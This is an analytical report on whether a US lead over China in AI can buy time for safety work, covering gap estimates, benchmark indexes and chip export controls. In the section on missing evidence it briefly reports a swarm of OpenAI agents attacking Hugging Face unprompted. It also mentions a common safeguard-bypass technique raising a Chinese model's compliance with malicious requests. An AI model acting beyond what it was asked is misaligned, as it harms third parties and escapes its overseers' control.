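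Some people who have worked at American AI companies say the companies do compete this hard. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei concedes that a leading company also accelerates the field, but says it can do more to pull others towards good safety practices. He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, a leader can choose caution, but its competitors still don't have to follow.

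Amodei's answer is the common law he described in 2025. A larger lead over China would help to pass one, because it would weaken the objection that regulation lets China win the race. But money is another obstacle. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that American policymakers had largely rejected both export controls and the kind of regulation Anthropic wanted, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year at stake. That money would be just as tempting if China were two years behind. In November 2026 he was still proposing an outline for federal legislation.

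Being careful may also slow a company less than Amodei's example implies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that avoids such setbacks gets back some of the time it spends on safety. Each company therefore has its own reason to be careful, but only about failures that would hurt the company itself.

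Anthropic has a stake in the argument because export controls restrain its Chinese competitors, some of which offer much cheaper models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its American competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and doubts that the industry should police itself. However, Anthropic gives up sales in China, and the kind of law Amodei wants would bind it too. In the 2025 interview he also favoured renting AI models to Chinese users for work on medicines and energy, while blocking uses such as weapons design. None of this settles whether he is right. But export controls would benefit Anthropic even if no company spent the extra time on safety, so the law requiring companies to do so is essential to the plan.

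### How China might respond

Export controls could push China to try harder without speeding up its progress. Brookings stressed that Chinese engineers were learning to use limited computing power more efficiently, and Amodei himself said that developers had found ways around the H800's slower links. But a method that saves computing power is just as useful to a company with more of it, so controls can make Chinese engineers more efficient and still leave them further behind.

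Anthropic also argues that the controls did not start China's drive to make its own chips, because Beijing had launched its main programmes years earlier. It cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. It adds that inventing more efficient methods takes many experiments, and therefore many chips. In the interview Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chip-making over 10 to 15 years, but expected the decisive period to come by 2030 at the latest.

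These replies address what China is able to do more than what it would want to do if it expected to fall permanently behind. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think its time to act was running out, and cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the advantage became lasting. The model by Roussel and colleagues contains a milder version of this danger, in which a country far enough behind loses its reason to join a pause. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry responded with hostility in September 2026, when Amodei asked Washington both to slow AI down and to keep chips from China.

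Anthropic believes that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that Washington needs leverage, but argues that China will never sign a deal that keeps it in second place. The two views are compatible only if the United States is willing to give up some of its advantage in return for an agreement.

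A lead also does not directly make the follower's models safer. Six months of American safety work would not fix a Chinese model released 18 months later. In the interview Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other model Anthropic had tested at withholding information about biological weapons, though he did not think it was dangerous yet. According to Anthropic's 2026 paper, a US government testing centre found that a later version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when a common technique for getting round safeguards was used, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. These figures do not show whether Chinese companies cut safety work because they were behind or simply gave it less priority.

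Amodei replies that safety methods can spread. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's, and he expects well-built AI to help defend against other developers' carelessly built AI. But the developers who are behind would have to want the safety methods. Defence would also have to keep pace with attack, which seems more likely for computer networks, where defenders can repair software in advance, than for a new disease.

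### How much time a lead buys

The two-year lead was a goal. Amodei estimated that the United States was actually seven to ten months ahead in January 2025, and in May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months". Six months of safety work would cut an eight-month lead to two months, and would put the United States a month behind if its lead were five months. It could instead spend a quarter of its lead on safety work, as in Amodei's example, but a quarter of five months is only about five weeks.

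Whether even six months would be enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the American lead is far shorter than that, he concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China, and should pause first to show that it is serious. Amodei is more hopeful and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The present lead is too short on either estimate, so they disagree mainly about whether a longer one would be enough.

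A lead also lasts only until the rival can copy it. In 2025 Amodei called it "quite challenging" to keep a hostile state from stealing the best models for two years. Anthropic's security was then strong but fairly ordinary for a technology company, and well short of what it thought necessary against state spies. Amodei added that a thief could run a stolen model quite easily but would find it much harder to use it to develop the next model. Distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a slower way to copy. By July 2026 Anthropic was telling Washington that Chinese companies were using distillation to close the gap quickly, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*.

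Copying might also make it safer for the United States to slow down. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that if foreign developers depend on what American companies release, they would slow down when the Americans did, and the United States would keep its lead. The essay calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release comes from American models. If the share is large, Amodei's calculation is too pessimistic, because it assumes that China keeps advancing at full speed while the United States waits.

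Parrack would draw on a different advantage, AI computing power. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Because research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, the American company would do research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. At equal capability, it could match its rival's pace with about 29 per cent of its computing power (1 divided by 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security or serving customers. If it used twice as much as its rival for research, it would pull ahead and still have about 43 per cent left.

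If the estimates are right, using extra computing power for safety is better than using up a fixed lead, because the extra power is available every month. But more chips wouldn't speed up all safety work, since some of it requires people to think or to watch how a system behaves over time. China could also pool its computing power in a single project while American companies kept theirs apart. And a company that gave most of its chips to safety would soon fall behind an American competitor that did not, so this plan needs a US law as much as Amodei's does.

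Months are a crude measure of a lead. Bauschard asks what the lead is in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots, factories or working military systems. Being six months behind in finding flaws in the software that runs its power stations could be very dangerous for a country, while the same gap on a mathematics test may do no harm. A government would probably refuse to slow down its work on finding such flaws even if its general lead were comfortable.

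### The evidence that was missing

In February 2025 Amodei said that no evidence of danger was strong enough to make two superpowers hold back. But in September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced of the need to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to.

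His test in 2025 was whether evidence could move both governments, and persuading the head of one American company falls well short of that. Beijing could read the attack as a failure by OpenAI, an interpretation Amodei warned other American developers against. The most convincing evidence of danger is also likely to come from very capable systems, by which time the prize will also look close, so the same event could make both governments more afraid of AI and less willing to stop.

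## The gap between American and Chinese models since 2023

Amodei's plan requires the United States to have a lead long enough that it can use part of it to work on safety. Estimates from 2026 put that lead anywhere from about six weeks to ten months. Anyone can test the released models, so most of the disagreement is about which tests to use and how to convert the scores into months of lead.

### From test scores to months

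The simplest way to measure the gap is to count the time between the releases of the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese model to match it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024, a gap of 14 months.

A single test is a poor basis for this. A model can be strong in programming and weak in mathematics, and a test stops separating models once they all do well on it. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many tests. It gives each model a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which is higher if the test separates weak and strong models sharply. The model's expected score on the test is

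1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. For example, if a test had a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 88 per cent. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the published results, so it can compare models scored on different tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

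Epoch found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models were on average seven months behind American ones, with a minimum gap of four months and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American. To measure the gap on each day, Epoch took the best Chinese score so far and counted back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

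The gap also grows between releases. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the score an American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 64 days earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated a gap of 93 days as of 3 December, although neither model had changed. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) then reported that Kimi had reached the American level within 93 days, which adds 29 days to the time it took. An average over every day, like Epoch's, includes this waiting time and so tends to be longer than the gap on release days.

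The table below applies the simple method to Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026. Each Chinese model in it was the best from China when it came out.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American model to reach that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 |
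| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 |

A small revision to a score can match a Chinese model to a different American one, and because those American models may have been released months apart, the measured gap can change a great deal. On these scores, R1 was 34 days behind OpenAI's o1. Raschka, using a different index, puts R1 130 days behind, a gap that dates back to OpenAI's release of o1-preview in September 2024. On the earlier scores that Epoch used for its seven-month average, the gap never fell below four months.

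### Other measures

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed, so analysts often use the lag of open-weight models as a stand-in for the Chinese lag. Epoch AI made such estimates in October 2025 and May 2026. The two lags are not quite the same, since Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

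The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* also compares open and closed models, using 17 tests. Eight are private, so developers cannot see the questions in advance. In spring 2026, CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, made its own estimate of the Chinese lag. In July, a pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed Kimi K3 on Epoch's index and on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which the firm designed to compare models across several years.

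| Estimate | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, Chinese models | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
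| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which usually makes it look smaller. Stanford HAI's AI Index cites a ranking based on user votes, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. The top scores were around 1,500, so the lead was about 40 points. Under the ranking's usual formula, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The ranking is a good measure of how similar the two models seem in conversation, but many of the questions people ask are too easy to separate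 the best models.

ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap was 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record. A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. In the summer of 2026 Kimi K3 was 5.2 points below the best American model on Epoch's index. That was 3 per cent because the scores were around 160, but it was equivalent to more than four months of progress.

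### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models seem to conflict. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points below the best closed one. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. At that rate, an 8-point gap should mean a lag of nearly seven months, but Epoch AI reports a lag of four.

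The main reason is that Epoch uses a generous rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Every score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculates the whole index many times, each time from a random resample of the test results. It treats an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, so a model can qualify even if it is probably weaker. If Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average gap would be six months.

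The remaining difference of less than a month is small enough to come from averaging. The frontier rises in jumps when companies release models, and the rate of 14 points a year smooths them out. The 8-point estimate is also uncertain, with Epoch's 90 per cent interval running from 7 to 11 points, or six to more than nine months at 14 points a year.

One therefore has to go back four months to find a frontier model that was not clearly better than the Chinese one. The six-month figure is a better guide to how long the United States could pause, because a Chinese model that is only possibly level has probably not caught up.

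### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 tests, in which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models had come out in the previous seven weeks, so on these results China had nearly caught up.

scaling01 points out that Moonshot had chosen the tests. Two thirds of them measured work with images or work as an agent, and none covered long documents, cybersecurity or biology. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. But it was level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. The gap was more than seven months in one field and close to zero in another.

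The choice of fields also explains why the two indexes disagree about Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis sets each test's weight by hand, and in July it gave 58 per cent of the weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Kimi was strong. scaling01 considers Artificial Analysis's result a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. In Epoch's index, a test's influence depends on its difficulty and slope, which Epoch estimates statistically. scaling01 had only a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3. The later score was almost two points higher but still fell between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro.

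Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on the Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that day that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No earlier Chinese model had been so close to the top of that index with its weights about to become public.

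The gap on the index soon widened again. Artificial Analysis moved to a new version that gives 60 per cent of the weight to questions it keeps private and 55 per cent to complex agent tasks. The best American model was then 12 points ahead of the best Chinese one. By 8 December the gap was 18 points, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the top Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, at 47, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best American score had risen by 7 points in little more than a month and the best Chinese score by 1.

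The measured gap grew by 15 points in about six weeks. Six of those points came from new models and reflect a change in the race. The other nine came from the change of tests, which corrected what people believed in October.

### What the public scores leave out

Part of the correction may reflect tuning, in which developers train a model to do well on widely used tests. Epoch thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more aggressively, because their models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do. That would fit the four-month difference between public and private tests in *How far behind are open models?*. But private tests often cover different skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. American developers also have reasons to tune their models to well-known tests.

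A country with cheaper models is further ahead than the best scores suggest, because a cheap model can be used on more problems or make more attempts at the same one. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro offered nearly the best performance for less money. It cost half as much per unit of text as Opus 5.5, though it produced 150 million units in the Intelligence Index tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. By December, Huxiu reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at about 1 dollar a task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about 5 dollars.

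Distillation raises Chinese models' scores without an equal gain in their developers' ability to advance on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese companies of it. A Moonshot representative replied that Kimi K3's gains came from new designs, including a new way for the model to handle long texts (She Zongming, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). She Zongming, a Chinese commentator, concedes that it looked bad when Chinese companies released little of note for two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro then improved on Kimi K3 despite those defences, which the commentator takes as proof that Chinese progress does not depend on copying.

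That evidence is suggestive but weak. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, and a company could use outputs it had collected before the defences improved. scaling01 found that Chinese scores on the Intelligence Index had been rising faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite the American advantage in computing power. Distillation could explain that, but so could tuning, or the fact that using a known approach is easier than finding a new one.

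In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the progress Chinese developers make with their own chips, people and data from the progress they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. The more Chinese progress depends on the United States, the more it would slow along with American progress, as the essay *America First* also suggests.

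Public scores also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had access to a powerful model called Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April for limited use. Counting from February instead of April adds six weeks to the American lead. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could hide another month of that lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less reason to delay a model for safety tests that few of them publish.

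scaling01 used Mythos Preview to make a useful distinction. Most estimates look back and ask when the American frontier was where China is now. A forward-looking estimate asks when China will reach the present American frontier. From Kimi K3's score, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would take 7 to 10.6 months from April to match Mythos Preview. It may have taken less. scaling01 judged Mythos Preview to be about as capable as Claude Fable 5, and on the Progress Index Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 in October, six and a half months after April. The two indexes differ, so this is only a rough check, but it gives no sign that the forward gap was much longer than scaling01 expected.

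### The race among American companies

The American lead has changed hands often. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, the best model in the world came from these companies:

| Company in the lead | From | Model that took the lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
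| OpenAI | September 2024 | o1-mini |
| Google | March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | o3 |
| Google | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |

Google held the lead for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days that winter. Some changes in the lead were too small to be sure of, including the first, when Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points. In September and October 2026, all three companies released new flagship models within weeks of one another. She Zongming remarks that they were publicly supporting a slowdown at the time. Anthropic led again in early December with Claude Fable 5.2.

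American AI companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese competitors. When Anthropic's Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, it was 0.8 points ahead of OpenAI's best model, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more than four months behind Fable 5 in July. If Anthropic had stopped work that summer, OpenAI would probably have passed it long before Moonshot did.

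A close domestic race seems to be enough to keep companies releasing new models. The lead among American companies changed three times between February and June 2024, when the best Chinese models were only beginning to match GPT-4. The companies had little to fear from China at that point, though they may have expected it to catch up. The arrival of reasoning models helps explain why the frontier's progress sped up from about 6 points a year to 14, so the rivalry cannot be the whole explanation.

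Chinese companies also compete with one another for the lead. Between January and July 2026, the best Chinese score on Epoch's index belonged in turn to Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Moonshot. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American leaders with a rotating group of dozens of Chinese companies. With so many developers, a setback at one company does little to slow the country as a whole.

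### Narrower, wider or the same

The gap narrowed from about 14 months in early 2024 to between one and four months in January 2025. It has since fluctuated without a clear trend. On Epoch's scores, the release-day lag was more than seven months in December 2025 and a little over four in July 2026. On the Progress Index, it was about two months in early November and three in early December.

Estimates of how the gap has changed since 2023 depend on the tests used. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb uses the Intelligence Index and finds that the lag of open-weight models peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between two and three and a half months. *How far behind are open models?* instead finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 a month later and has been larger since. Tasks that were hard in 2023 are easy now, so SemiAnalysis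 used different tests for different periods when it compared open and closed models in August 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, argues that closed models keep making new kinds of work possible, which leaves open ones permanently catching up. Tests can measure that kind of lead only once they include the new work.

The newest evidence suggests a wider gap. American scores rose much faster than Chinese ones in November. Late that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind because of export controls, the state of Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation. But a few weeks are too short to show a trend, and the two quiet months before Kimi K3.1 Pro had also led many people to think China was falling behind. As of early December 2026, three months is a reasonable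 estimate of the gap between released models on public tests. A real American lead of six months or more is quite plausible, given private tests and the stronger models that companies have not released.

AI that does AI research could widen the gap faster than any of these causes. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26 per cent of research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1 per cent, and that agents at OpenAI do 5.7 working days' worth of work per researcher each day, up from half a day. These figures measure how much work AI does, and progress may not speed up in proportion because experiments still take chips and time.

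Suppose China is 5 points behind and both countries advance by 14 points a year, which puts China a little over four months behind. If AI research then doubled the American pace for a year while China's stayed the same, the gap would grow to 19 points. The best Chinese model would match an American one from about eight months earlier. But at its old pace, China would need about 16 months to reach the level the United States had by then, twice the lag given by the backward-looking measure that most analysts use.

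The pace of Chinese progress might change, however. Kimi K3 was already as good as the best American model at writing code for AI chips, which helps researchers run experiments faster. If Chinese developers have research tools only three months behind the American ones, their work should soon speed up. But tilmanr and Schaeffer also attribute some Chinese progress to help from American models, and Chinese developers would lose much of that help if American companies kept their best research models to themselves. The gap between released models could then stay small for a while even as the gap including unreleased models grew.

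## American chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's AI development with export controls that limit its access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei and Anthropic want to use the controls to lengthen the American lead and gain time for safety work. This plan works only if the controls reduce the computing power that Chinese developers can use, and if computing power still determines who is ahead.

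### What the limits measure

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export controls. In October 2022 it restricted chips that were fast at calculating and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Exchange speed matters because developers spread a large training run over thousands of chips, which must constantly share results. Nvidia's H800 complied because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

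The October 2023 revision stopped using link speed as a test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800. BIS also began to measure density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get round the limit with many small chips. According to the legal site Mondaq, BIS added 13 organisations involved in AI to the Entity List, which names customers that suppliers need a licence to serve.

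In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to the whole world with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or the diffusion rule. The rule limited most countries to buying computing power equal to about 50,000 H100s each by 2027. It also covered the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models whose training used more than 10^26 total arithmetic operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

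| Rule | Main limits | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800 for processing and 600 gigabytes a second for links | How fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800, or of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | How fast a chip calculates, in total and for its size |
| January 2025 (never enforced) | 790 million TPP for most countries; 10^26 operations for model weights | A country's purchases of chips; the arithmetic used to train one model |
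| January 2026 | TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Which chips may qualify for a licence to China |
| November 2026 | 12 million TPP in total | The computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese companies |

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but it runs trained models well because it reads its memory faster than the H100 does. In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for the H20 too, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge. The technology think tank ITIF (2025) objected that the decision would weaken American companies and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

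By July the administration had decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China after all, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Phenomenal World (2025) reported that others assumed Trump wanted concessions in the coming trade talks. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

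On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that China could buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and its equivalents. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half its sales in the United States. The chips also had to go to an American laboratory for testing, and would presumably incur a 25 per cent tariff when they entered the United States, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

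By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had asked for, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, calculated that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level with xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March, so the approved chips would have been enough for three such centres.

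Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

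Bessent's explanation is probably incomplete. Nvidia complained that licensing had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions. Chinese companies could also use better chips than the H200 without importing them.

### Rented chips

Until November 2026 the controls applied to the sale of chips and did not stop a Chinese company from renting computing time on them in Malaysia. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. The decision not to enforce the diffusion rule had also allowed the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation than the H200, without a licence, according to Chris McGuire, a former State Department official cited in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. An industry source quoted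 in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* thought that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies this way. BIS closed that route at the end of May 2026 but let data centres keep using the chips they had.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. It also cites government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that American companies are not allowed to sell to China.

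On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on rented computing. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, an unusual arrangement that followed a public quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s). Linked data centres count as one. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

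Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington regards as likely transit points. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes exemptions for American companies that report monthly and for the recommendation systems of shops and social networks. The rule formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

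The limit should stop Chinese companies from renting enough computing power in one place to train a frontier model. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H200s would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The limit hinders running finished models less, because a company can spread that work over many small, unconnected data centres.

Much depends on enforcement, which has been slow. In 2024, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. Officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security put Megaspeed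 on the Entity List later that month.

### How much computing power China has

China makes few AI chips of its own. Anthropic and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* both put Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures are generous to Huawei because they are based on it making 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public figure, and 4 million in 2027. The percentage still falls because Nvidia's output grows faster. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, gives a lower range for 2026. He estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, about 1 to 2 per cent of the American figure of 6.89 million.

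Chinese developers have much more computing power than these figures suggest, because they also use foreign chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares all the AI computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use. It considers two policies. In the first, Trump allows Chinese companies to rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In the second, Washington withdraws the H200 licences and strictly enforces its limits on smuggling and renting.

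| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chip-making grows strongly | In 2030, if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow supervised renting | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

Strict controls roughly double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from 6 times as much as China to 12 times. By 2030, China's own chip factories matter at least as much as American policy. The United States ends up with five times as much computing power as China whether it enforces strict controls and China's chip-making succeeds, or it allows renting and China's chip-making struggles.

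### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, argues that Chinese developers have talent, energy and data but too few chips, and that they stay close to American developers by smuggling and renting chips and by distilling American models. It describes two ways the contest could go.

In the first scenario, Washington closes these routes and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. If an American company then released a model that was as big an advance as Mythos Preview was in 2026, China would not have a similar model until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world would rely on American AI, and Washington could use its lead to bargain with Beijing over AI governance and trade.

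In the second scenario, Washington leaves the routes open or loosens the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres around the world with older Chinese chips, which China can spare because American chips meet its domestic demand. This is Anthropic's reply to Huang and others who argue that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on the United States. If Anthropic is right, the sales would help Chinese companies compete abroad.

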